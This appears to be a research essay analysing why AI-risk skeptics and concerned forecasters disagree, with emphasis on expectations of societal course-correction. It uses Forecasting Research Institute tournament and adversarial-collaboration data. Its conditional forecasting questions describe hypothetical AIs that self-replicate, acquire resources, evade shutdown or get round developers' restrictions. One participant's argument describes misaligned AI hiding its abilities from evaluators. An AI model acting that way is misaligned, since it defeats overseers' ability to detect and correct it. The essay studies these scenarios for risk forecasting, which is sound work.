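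Beliefs about society's response also affect the earlier estimate of alignment difficulty. Carlsmith's 40% allows for the possibility that regulation, liability and public backlash could make companies wary of systems they don't trust. The superforecasters' median was 58%. They may have had less confidence in such pressures than he did, or they may have had more but thought the technical problem was harder, and we can't tell which from the medians.

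The product of the medians can also differ from the median overall estimate, because the forecaster in the middle on one question may be at an extreme on the next. The superforecasters' final medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the overall risk was 1%. In the first round, the medians multiplied to 0.9%, but the overall median was 0.3%. Individual answers on trillion-dollar damage ranged from 0.001% to 100%. So the split divides up a 25-fold gap, whereas the superforecasters' own overall estimate was only five times lower than Carlsmith's. Still, the main result holds in both rounds. In the first, trillion-dollar damage and disempowerment together accounted for 106% of the gap, because the other premises on balance narrowed it slightly.

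Disagreement about the speed of AI progress can also look like disagreement about correction. Suppose Ann and Ben both put *D* at 20%, and agree that correction would work 10% of the time if AI advanced quickly and 90% of the time if it advanced slowly. Ann thinks there is a 90% chance of fast progress, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. Ann's *c* is then 18% and her risk estimate is 16.4%, while Ben's *c* is 82% and his estimate is 3.6%. In the formula, the entire gap comes from *c*, even though they agree about how society would respond at either speed. Conditional forecasts, in which people say how likely catastrophe would be if some other event happened, can help separate these beliefs.

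### The trouble with multiplying stages

Yudkowsky calls this way of estimating risk the multiple-stage fallacy and considers it "a doomed methodology". *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than Silver first thought, so Silver should have assigned higher probabilities to the later stages.

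The same could apply to AI. If misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite many warnings, either AI is harder to control than expected or society is worse at responding. Either would make disempowerment more likely. The superforecasters' 5% may therefore be too low if they did not fully imagine that situation. Carlsmith told Soares that he was thinking of revising his own figure for disempowerment to reflect a stronger link between the two premises.

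People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. Soares pointed out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith had included a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. But he had deliberately kept his figures consistent, so this was a weak test of whether the number of stages affected his estimate.

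Carlsmith's defence was that some claims really do require many things to happen. The chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them is tiny, and estimating it in one step would be foolish. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that leaving a claim whole can hide how much it requires. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the reverse error, in which a long list of alternative routes to an event can make it seem too likely.

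Society needs to succeed at only one stage if the stages lead to catastrophe, but at all of them if they lead to safety. Soares suggested that survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival. Eli Lifland raised a similar objection in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

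A different breakdown gives correction a stage of its own. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave these chances of escape:

- a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents;
- a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough;
- a 70% chance that researchers otherwise solve alignment;
- a 60% chance that near misses lead people to shut the AI down;
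- a 20% chance that it couldn't defeat humanity anyway.

The remaining risk is 2.6%. Without the shutdown stage, it would be 6.5%. If course-correction also includes solving alignment after ordinary training has failed, and that stage is also removed, the risk rises to 22%. So the belief reduces this estimate by a factor of 2.5 or about 8, depending on what counts as correction.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the blogger had counted some reasons for optimism twice. One reason for expecting researchers to solve alignment was that they could steer AI systems with rewards and punishments in training, but that stage of the estimate already assumed that such training had failed. Another was that they could catch AI systems scheming. Harms answered that catching a system doesn't repair it, and that if the discovery persuades people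 to stop, it should be counted in the stage about shutting the AI down.

### One probability, several kinds of doubt

A low estimate may come from evidence that catastrophe won't happen, or from a lack of evidence that it will. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that forecasters report these separately. For example, if a die has one side showing a star, two blank sides and three that nobody has seen, the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance. If we leave out the unseen sides, the probability of a star is the evidence for it divided by the evidence for and against combined, which is 1/3.

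Lohn applies this to a skeptic group at 0.1% and a concerned group at 25%, a 250-fold gap. Both groups could give the same weight, 0.05%, to the evidence for catastrophe. The skeptics would reach 0.1% if they gave 49.95% to the evidence against it and 50% to ignorance. The concerned group would reach 25% if they gave 0.15% to the evidence against it and 99.8% to ignorance. Confidence that society will respond is one kind of evidence against catastrophe, so in principle it could explain a very large gap even between people who find the case for danger equally strong.

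These figures only show what is possible, because nobody had asked the two groups for them. Lohn infers from the groups' reasons that they also differed about the evidence for catastrophe. The concerned group cited cases of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, whereas the skeptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. A forecaster who shares that distrust might put disempowerment at 5% because it comes near the end of a long argument. The logarithmic split would give the same result if the forecaster instead had great faith in society's response.

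## What forecasters said when asked why they disagreed

Breaking an estimate into premises can show where two people differ, but not their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute had forecasters write down their reasons and argue about them, first in the 2022 tournament and then in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people in policy debates rarely state the probabilities they start from, and that the institute wanted to make those beliefs explicit.

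### The 2022 tournament

Most forecasting tournaments reward people for being right, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described this problem shortly before the tournament began, and added that short-term clues to such distant outcomes are hard to find. So for long-run questions the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts. They also gave prizes for good written explanations. Participants worked through four stages between June and October, first alone and then in teams. Experts and superforecasters argued with each other only in the later stages.

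The table gives the median estimates for AI. Extinction here means a human population below 5,000.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The ratio would shrink in this way if the groups disagreed partly about when AI will become dangerous, but timing can't explain the whole disagreement. When the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that human-level or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 rose more than fourfold, but only to about 1%.

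Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear and biological risks, but Rosenberg and colleagues note that the gap was much larger for AI. A general distrust of institutions could raise all these estimates, but wouldn't by itself explain why the gap was larger for AI. Despite this disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

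Four months of discussion hardly moved either side. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and had little fear of soon being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. That fits the second explanation, but someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous around 2040 would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the short-run questions, so accuracy doesn't settle the matter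 either.

Some critics thought the wrong people had taken part, or that participants hadn't tried hard enough. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Peter McCluskey, a participant who didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and Damien Laird, who saw team discussion fall off as the tournament went on. The organisers say their experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. But about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A larger share of the experts also dropped out (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). The experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually worried about AI, which would have raised their median forecast.

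### Eight weeks with 22 people

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 study partly to test these complaints. Of the 11 skeptics, nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and stood out for careful reasoning and willingness to collaborate. For the concerned group, the team wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

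Choosing people for their extreme views makes a disagreement easier to study but also exaggerates it. The concerned group's final median was 167 times the skeptics', but the ratio for extinction in the tournament was 8. The study also can't separate people's views of AI from their backgrounds, because most of the skeptics were professional generalists and everyone in the concerned group was a specialist of some kind. If superforecasters tend to distrust long arguments about any subject, that tendency would look like a difference between skeptics and concerned people in general.

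The skeptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. Before the discussions, the skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, which argue that AI could transform the world within decades. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. The skeptics therefore had ample opportunity to hear the case for concern, so the fact that they didn't change their minds is stronger evidence than the fact that the concerned group didn't. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views and find questions whose answers would change their minds.

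The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The medians therefore moved slightly closer together, although the skeptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. By the end, the least worried member of the concerned group was at 2.4% and the most worried skeptic was at 2%, so these two were much closer to each other than to their own groups' medians. The lowest forecasts among the skeptics were 0.0001%, and the highest was 20,000 times that, so any single explanation of "the skeptics' view" will fit some of them badly.

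The institute published the full 150-page report in March 2024. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a 17-page peer-reviewed article by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, followed in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*. The report's subtitle refers to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while the article's refers only to its "limits".

People seldom abandon their position in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of 29 scholars who had completed one. Asked whether it had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run new studies together to find the conditions under which each side's idea held, which the forecasters couldn't do for predictions about 2100.

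### Guardrails, immune systems and launch codes

Society's response was one of the study's four main subjects of disagreement. Skeptics expected people to take safety seriously without much persuasion. One thought that testers and hackers, including hostile ones working for governments, would probe any AI system with a critical job very hard. Kim had become more confident about regulation since the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and expected everyone to care more as AI grew more powerful. Flint doubted that strong AI would have access to major systems for much of the century. James, who compared humanity to an immune system, imagined AI systems that searched for misaligned ones, and further systems that checked the ones doing the searching.

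James concluded from this comparison that evidence of an AI having done something bad would not be enough to justify a higher estimate, because people would respond to it. But an immune system learns from infections that the body survives, so the comparison holds only if society survives the early attacks. James also raised the warning paradox, and admitted that it was perhaps unwise to be more confident of progress on AI safety than the people doing the research.

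Rosenberg and colleagues list another skeptical argument, that governments are usually effective at regulation. In the quotation they give as support, the speaker says that regulators had slowed down self-driving cars and that governments, being averse to risk, might similarly clamp down on AI after a warning shot. The speaker was one of the study's moderators, on a call with a concerned participant, and the report quotes no skeptic making the same point. Self-driving cars are also an easy case for regulators, because a crash on a public road is hard to miss and the authorities can take the cars off the road.

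The concerned group thought society had handled earlier global dangers badly. Riley cited several times when the world came close to nuclear war, and a long period when the launch password was a row of zeros. Riley asked whether anyone thought the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis had been 0.1%, which is close to the skeptics' median for AI. Riley also thought governments had done poorly on climate change, even though many people believed, perhaps wrongly, that it would cause extinction. Riley conceded that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had some effect.

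Riley also argued that rules usually come years after the first problems, and that a company may accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe in return for a much larger chance of great wealth. For example, if 20 companies each take an independent 1% risk, each can think its own behaviour reasonable, but the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 18%. Vincent added that models would soon spread to less responsible developers, and that companies would have strong incentives to let AI systems act without supervision.

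The report quotes only Riley and Vincent on the concerned side of this argument, so it is hard to know how many of the other nine found it important.

### Who changed their minds, and why

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave policy responses as the reason. Their estimates fell by a combined 38 percentage points, out of 55 for all six, although one person accounted for 30 of the 38.

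The group's median fell only because the person in the middle, who was one of the three, went from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' median likewise rose to 0.12% because the person in the middle moved to that figure, partly because they were uncertain how AI would develop and partly because they suspected it would prove too useful for people to restrict. Beliefs about society's response therefore contributed to both shifts, but this coincidence mostly shows how much the median of 11 people can depend on one of them.

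Another skeptic went from 3% to 2% after coming to expect that regulation would restrict open-source AI and nearly halt progress. That is a prediction about society's response, but the risk falls because technology slows rather than because safety measures improve. Other skeptics gave reasons that had nothing to do with society. One doubled a very low estimate because most other people's were higher. Another realised their estimate should already be higher, because they saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards.

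During the study, GPT-4 was new and politicians were starting to pay attention to AI, so participants could see society responding while they debated whether it would. The three concerned participants were reacting mainly to the news and to their own further thinking, so their changes are little evidence of how persuasive the skeptics were.

These changes also didn't match what the concerned group had said about policy, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. Its members had often expected particular new rules to make little difference to their estimates. One possible explanation is that a law covers only particular dangers, while a sudden change in public attention suggests that society might respond to many. If so, asking about individual laws would leave out much of what people believe about course-correction.

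At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants for their main disagreement with the other side. No concerned participant named policy responses. Three skeptics named the long chain of events that extinction would require, and some others mentioned society's response. Blake thought humans had "a far stronger collective sense of self preservation" than the concerned group seemed to believe.

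This is fairly good evidence that the concerned group didn't see policy as the main point of dispute. But policy is only part of society's response, and both groups raised other parts of it under different headings. One of the concerned group's best arguments was that short-term incentives would make AI laboratories careless. Teshi called the leading laboratories "reckless" and said they were failing to take even simple precautions. Skeptics thought that humans would probably solve alignment and control. Ume and Teshi, both in the concerned group, listed among the skeptics' best arguments the claim that dangers would become apparent while there was still time to deal with them.

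The groups also gave different weight to society's response. Skeptics often said that forecasters should consider AI's abilities together with how people would react to them. Blake thought that people assessing the risk should look at "our collective vulnerabilities" at least as much as at technical progress. The concerned group focused more on what goals a very capable AI would have and what it could do. Someone who thinks an AI could defeat any response would also think the quality of the response hardly matters, and so has little reason to name it as the main disagreement.

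### What the skeptics expected instead

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider range of outcomes. They defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and measured well-being as the median country's score on a ten-point survey scale. The table shows some of the results, with ratios calculated from unrounded figures.

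| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Concerned divided by skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 18 |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% | 800 |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% | 2.8 |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 10% | 25.5% | 0.4 |
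| Powerful AI built but not widely deployed | 4% | 20.4% | 0.2 |
| No powerful AI | 12% | 10% | 1.2 |

The skeptics gave five times as much probability as the concerned group to a world where powerful AI is built but not widely deployed. The question allowed for "coordinated human decisions, prohibitive costs to deployment, or some other reason", so the difference could reflect faith in human restraint, or an expectation that the AI would be too expensive to use. High costs could prevent deployment without anyone acting to fix a danger.

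Even if human restraint accounted for all of the skeptics' 20.4%, the effect would be small. Their median probability that powerful AI would exist by 2100 was 90%, so humanity would hold it back in about 23% of those cases. The same calculation gives about 5% for the concerned group. If holding AI back removed all the danger, and the danger was otherwise the same in every case, this difference would lower the skeptics' estimate by a factor of only 1.2. The factor could be larger if society mainly held back the systems that would have been dangerous. But most of what skeptics said about guardrails and testing concerned AI that people do use, which this question doesn't cover.

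The extinction questions are a better test. Society has to prevent deliberate misuse as well as misalignment, so someone who strongly trusts society to respond well should give low estimates for both. The skeptics' estimates were lower for both, but by a factor of 18 for misuse and 800 for an AI that intentionally kills everyone. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from beliefs about AI's own goals and powers. A skeptic might still trust society to deal with a rogue AI but not with a human who has AI's help, though there is little sign of that in the participants' explanations.

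The skeptics also didn't expect society to manage AI especially well. They thought a very good future was less likely than the concerned group did, and a middling future more likely. They saw a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, compared with the concerned group's 40%. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being. The concerned group put nearly all of this risk before 2100. The skeptics' medians were 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% between 2200 and 3023.

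People who thought society would learn to control AI permanently would not give such figures. Some skeptics imagined that society would collapse in a catastrophe, then recover and avoid extinction by either controlling AI or deciding not to build it.

### Four other explanations

The difficulty of killing everyone explains some of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. The concerned group's median was therefore 32 times the skeptics', compared with 167 times for existential catastrophe, so on a logarithmic scale the gap was about a third smaller. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people accessible only by air or sea. Ike estimated that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence farming. Pascal,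 from the concerned group, answered that an AI might spend years winning public favour and reshaping the world until few people lived anywhere remote.

But this third may also include beliefs about whether society would fix the danger. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that skeptics might expect a successful response after an extreme disaster, which would stop the deaths before everyone died. The other two thirds of the gap remain even for a disaster that kills most people.

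The groups also disagreed about timing. Both thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, but the skeptics expected it to take much longer for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. Their median date was 2450, compared with 2045 for the other group, and three skeptics answered "never". Skeptics thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, and that robots would lag behind software. James said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

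The two sides started from different assumptions about what goals an AI would normally have. Gus, a skeptic, said that a sentient AI might be benevolent, indifferent or hostile. He put the chance that it would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected that a few other skeptics would find even this high. Riley thought that an AI would almost certainly prefer a world without humans unless its developers hit a "very narrow and delicate target". This disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same opinion of governments and companies.

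The last explanation is that the groups differed in how much they trusted theoretical argument. Blake, a skeptic, said that "reality usually overwhelms theory", and several other skeptics wanted to see real examples before taking the danger seriously. Wesley, from the concerned group, thought reference classes (past events similar enough to guide a forecast) were less useful for AI than for most subjects. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why the groups reason so differently, but suggest that training, personality and social incentives might all contribute.

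Teshi connected this difference to how each group estimated the risk. Skeptics tended to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group tended to list everything that must go right for it to survive. Two people who both give society an even chance of responding well could therefore reach very different estimates. One might think that a good response would prevent extinction, and that the other steps towards it have a combined probability of 10%, so their estimate is 5%. The other might think that survival requires both a good response and a solution to alignment. If they consider a solution 80% likely when society responds well, their estimate is 60%.

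## How forecasters would update on warning shots and new rules

The skeptics' explanations didn't make clear how much they were relying on society to fix AI dangers. One way to find out is to ask how their estimates would change if society did badly, or unexpectedly well. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to suppose some event had happened, usually by 2030, and to estimate the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. Together they thought of about 250 possible events. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

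For every event, a participant gave three probabilities: *P*(*U*), the chance of the catastrophe *U*; *P*(*C*), the chance of the event *C*; and *P*(*U* | *C*), the chance of the catastrophe if the event happens. The researchers could then work out the fourth, *P*(*U* | not *C*), because the two conditional estimates must average out to the original one:

*P*(*U*) = *P*(*C*) × *P*(*U* | *C*) + (1 − *P*(*C*)) × *P*(*U* | not *C*).

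Riley, for example, put the risk at 30%. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. Riley thought this was 20% likely and would lower the 30% estimate to 15% if it happened. Riley would then have to raise the estimate to 33.75% if it didn't happen, because the two revised estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average 30%. The team discarded 13 of 647 sets of answers because they broke this rule or implied absurd certainty.

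The rule also means that skeptics must think it unlikely that anything will greatly raise their estimate. A skeptic at 0.1%, for example, can give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1%.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own forecast. Measured in percentage points, a change from 0.1% to 0.2% would count for less than one from 15% to 18%, even though the risk doubles. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new estimate *p* and an old estimate *q*, it is

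*K*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

If *p* is right, this is the average gain in a standard accuracy score from using *p* in place of *q*. The value of information weights the gain from each answer by how likely that answer is:

*P*(*C*) × *K*(*P*(*U* | *C*), *P*(*U*)) + (1 − *P*(*C*)) × *K*(*P*(*U* | not *C*), *P*(*U*)).

Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance of an event that would lead her to raise her estimate to 28%. If the event didn't happen, she would lower her estimate to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the value of information from asking whether the event will happen is 0.0045. A perfect question, whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen, would have a value of 0.217, so Alice's question has about 2% of the maximum value. That was typical of the concerned group's better questions.

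The answers to many questions would not have changed a particular forecaster's estimate of catastrophic AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public repository of the study's data and code, gives the example of Eve, a skeptic who saw a 15% chance of severe AI-assisted cyberattacks but put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not they happened.

The value of discrimination is how much the answer to a question is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. To measure the gap between *p* and *q*, the researchers added the divergence in both directions:

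*J*(*p*, *q*) = *K*(*p*, *q*) + *K*(*q*, *p*).

The value of discrimination is the current *J* between two people minus the *J* they expect once the answer is known. A negative value means they expect the answer to widen the gap between them. Because they may disagree about how likely the event is, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds.

Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, show how this works. The question was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan effectively for copying themselves without help, acquire resources, and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment.

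| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gives a 15% chance that evaluators will find the abilities, and Yael gives 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds is 0.285, or a probability of 22.17%. *J* is 0.493 now, and would be 0.696 if evaluators found the abilities and 0.401 if they didn't. Weighted by that probability, the expected value of *J* is 0.466, about 5.35% lower than now. Rosenberg and colleagues reduce the 22.7-point gap by 5.35%, to an expected 21.48 points. A plain average of the two possible gaps gives about 21.7 points.

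Even this small narrowing depends on combining Yael's and Blake's odds. Yael can't expect her own estimate to fall on average, so using her 31.5% alone leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points. The gap shrinks only because the calculation gives some weight to Blake's opinion that evaluators probably won't find these abilities, a result that would make Yael worry less.

Yet this was the best question in the study for narrowing the disagreement between the two sides. It ranked first, in either its ten-minute or its hour-long version, for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The median skeptic would raise their risk forecast from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found these abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that. The median concerned participant saw a 25% chance, and would lower their risk forecast to 22.8% if evaluators didn't find them. So most of the expected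 narrowing comes from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if the abilities aren't found.

### Two disasters, the second one larger

The question most relevant to course-correction was about "escalating warning shots". The answer would be yes if AI caused two disasters by 2030. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second would have to come within three years of the first and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage. Misuse counted if it depended on recent advances in AI, so a terrorist attack with an AI-designed biological weapon would qualify, but ordinary drone attacks in Ukraine would not.

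Participants answered this question twice, first in about ten minutes and later in about an hour. They also gave a ten-minute answer about a single disaster that killed more than 10,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. Each figure is a median calculated separately, so the figures aren't always consistent with each other as one person's would be.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Concerned risk if it happens | Concerned risk if not | Skeptic risk if it happens | Skeptic risk if not |
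|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster (ten minutes) | 17% | 3% | 32% | 22% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Escalating disasters (ten minutes) | 9% | 0.2% | 37% | 23.3% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating disasters (an hour) | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 23.4% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

When the concerned group had ten minutes to consider escalating disasters, its median risk estimate rose from 25% to 37%. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%, below the original 25%. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Only eight members gave a usable short answer and seven a usable long one, so a few people could have moved the median a long way. The answers show that the same people can reach opposite conclusions about a warning shot depending on how long they think about it, but they are weak evidence that worried experts think disasters would make humanity safer.

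The skeptics' median rose from 0.1% to 1.3%, the largest increase any question produced in that group. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that escalating disasters would prove skeptics wrong about both how dangerous AI is and how well people control it. The second disaster would also mean that people's response to the first had not been enough.

If both disasters happened, visibly showing that society had failed to correct course, the two sides would disagree far less. The concerned group's median would be 13 times the skeptics', compared with 250 times at the start of the study. But both groups thought this outcome unlikely, so the question has little value of discrimination. For the median pair, the hour-long version would be expected to widen the gap slightly.

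Even after two disasters, 1.3% is a low estimate. In the formula *D* × (1 − *c*), someone who put *D*, the danger without correction, at 20% would still need to be 93.5% confident that society would prevent the catastrophe. That much confidence would be strange after society had failed to prevent the second disaster. More likely, the skeptics also thought that *D* was low, because AI systems would seldom have the goal of killing everyone or because achieving it would be too hard. This argument is slightly weaker because the damage threshold is low enough to count two expensive accidents that killed nobody.

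### Why the same event can be good and bad news

A warning shot is evidence about both *D* and *c*. Suppose somebody puts *D* at 40% and *c* at 50%, for a risk of 20%. Then an AI causes a disaster that persuades them AI is more dangerous than they thought, and they raise *D* to 50%. If they expect the disaster to frighten governments into acting, and raise *c* to 65%, their risk estimate falls to 17.5%. If they expect only a weak response, and raise *c* to 55%, it rises to 22.5%. So two people who agree about what the disaster revealed about AI could still change their risk estimates in opposite directions.

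On the METR question, Riley wrote that a finding of dangerous abilities would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, and added, "I don't know how it all washes out." James, a skeptic, thought people would probably respond by working harder on alignment and guardrails. Asked about an AI that starts copying itself and acquiring resources when told to book a table for dinner, Blake answered that such a limited warning shot "could decrease risk if it raised enough of an alarm", but that continuing or escalating harm would be more worrying.

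Ume gave the most extreme answer, putting the risk at 60% but lowering it to 3% if evaluators found that AI could replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Ume thought a misaligned system clever enough to do all this would be unlikely to show it to evaluators when it had little chance of taking over, so a system that did show it was probably aligned. This reasoning has little to do with society's response, so a forecaster who lowers their estimate after a warning doesn't necessarily have faith in institutions.

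Another ten-minute question resembled the hospital example on a larger scale. Participants supposed that developers had tried to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million, after it sought power by, for instance, taking control of a bank account or getting around its developers' restrictions. Both groups would treat this as bad news even though it could be a successful correction, apparently because the misbehaviour would worry them more than the response would reassure them. The concerned group's median risk estimate would be 30% if it happened and 17.8% if it didn't, while the skeptics' would be 0.20% and 0.12%.

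Public alarm had a similar effect on the concerned group. If at least 15% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem in a 2030 Gallup poll, the group's median forecast would be 25%, compared with 20.5% otherwise. An alarmed public might demand better rules, but its alarm would probably be a response to something that had already happened.

Economic growth divided people even more evenly. The researchers asked about a year before 2070 in which world output exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%. Ten participants would raise their risk estimates if this happened, eight would lower them, and four would not change them. Vincent, in the concerned group, would go up to 60%, and thought that an AI capable of such growth would have much in common with one capable of destroying the world. Stella, in the same group, would go down to 1%. The question excluded anything produced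 by AI outside human control, so Stella took such growth to mean that people had learned to control very capable systems.

### The rules each side expected

On the ten-minute questions, skeptics usually gave new rules a lower probability than the concerned group did. We would expect the opposite if skeptics were less worried because they expected more regulation.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Concerned risk if it happens | Concerned risk if not | Skeptic risk if it happens | Skeptic risk if not |
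|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| US implements at least 4 of 12 listed policies (ten minutes) | 65% | 15% | 20% | 22.9% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| US implements at least 5 of the same 12 (an hour) | 36% | 50% | 18% | 27.8% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| International AI safety body including the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17% | 22.2% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
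| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 21.8% | 0.09% | 0.10% |

The 12 policies came from a list of tentative ideas for US AI policy that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published in April 2023. The long version of that question required one more policy than the short version, so forecasts for it should have been lower. The concerned group's median did fall, from 65% to 36%, but the skeptics' median rose from 15% to 50%, ending up above the concerned group's. The skeptics may have thought harder, or the news in the meantime may have made regulation look more likely. In either case, these forecasts are too unstable to show which side expected more rules.

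Disagreement about whether the US would pass this package explains little of the gap between the two groups. In the long version, the skeptics were more optimistic, giving the policies a 50% chance compared with the concerned group's 36%. At that chance, the concerned group's figures imply an average risk of about 24.3%. If the group adopted the skeptics' 50% and changed nothing else, the average would be 22.9%, or about 1.4 percentage points lower.

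Adopting the rules wouldn't bring the groups together either. All 11 concerned participants said they would lower their estimates if the US implemented at least five of the policies, but their median would still be 18%, or 180 times the skeptics'. The concerned group also thought it 80% likely that the US would require testing, and its median risk estimate was the same with or without that requirement. Most of its members seem to have expected rules that would leave most of the danger in place.

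The skeptics' median, by contrast, would barely change whether or not any of these rules appeared. It would be only 0.14% even if the US implemented fewer than five of the policies. So the main issue for the concerned group was whether rules would be sufficient, while the skeptics didn't seem to think these particular rules were necessary. The skeptics may have thought there was little to correct, or they may have been relying on kinds of correction that none of the policy questions covered, such as engineers fixing faults or companies withdrawing dangerous products.

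Because of this difference, learning whether new rules passed could drive the groups further apart. For the median pair, the short version of the policy question had a value of discrimination of −7.1% of the maximum. Skeptics thought four of the policies were unlikely to pass. If those policies failed, the concerned group would become more worried and the skeptics would hardly change their views.

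### What a pause would show about the world

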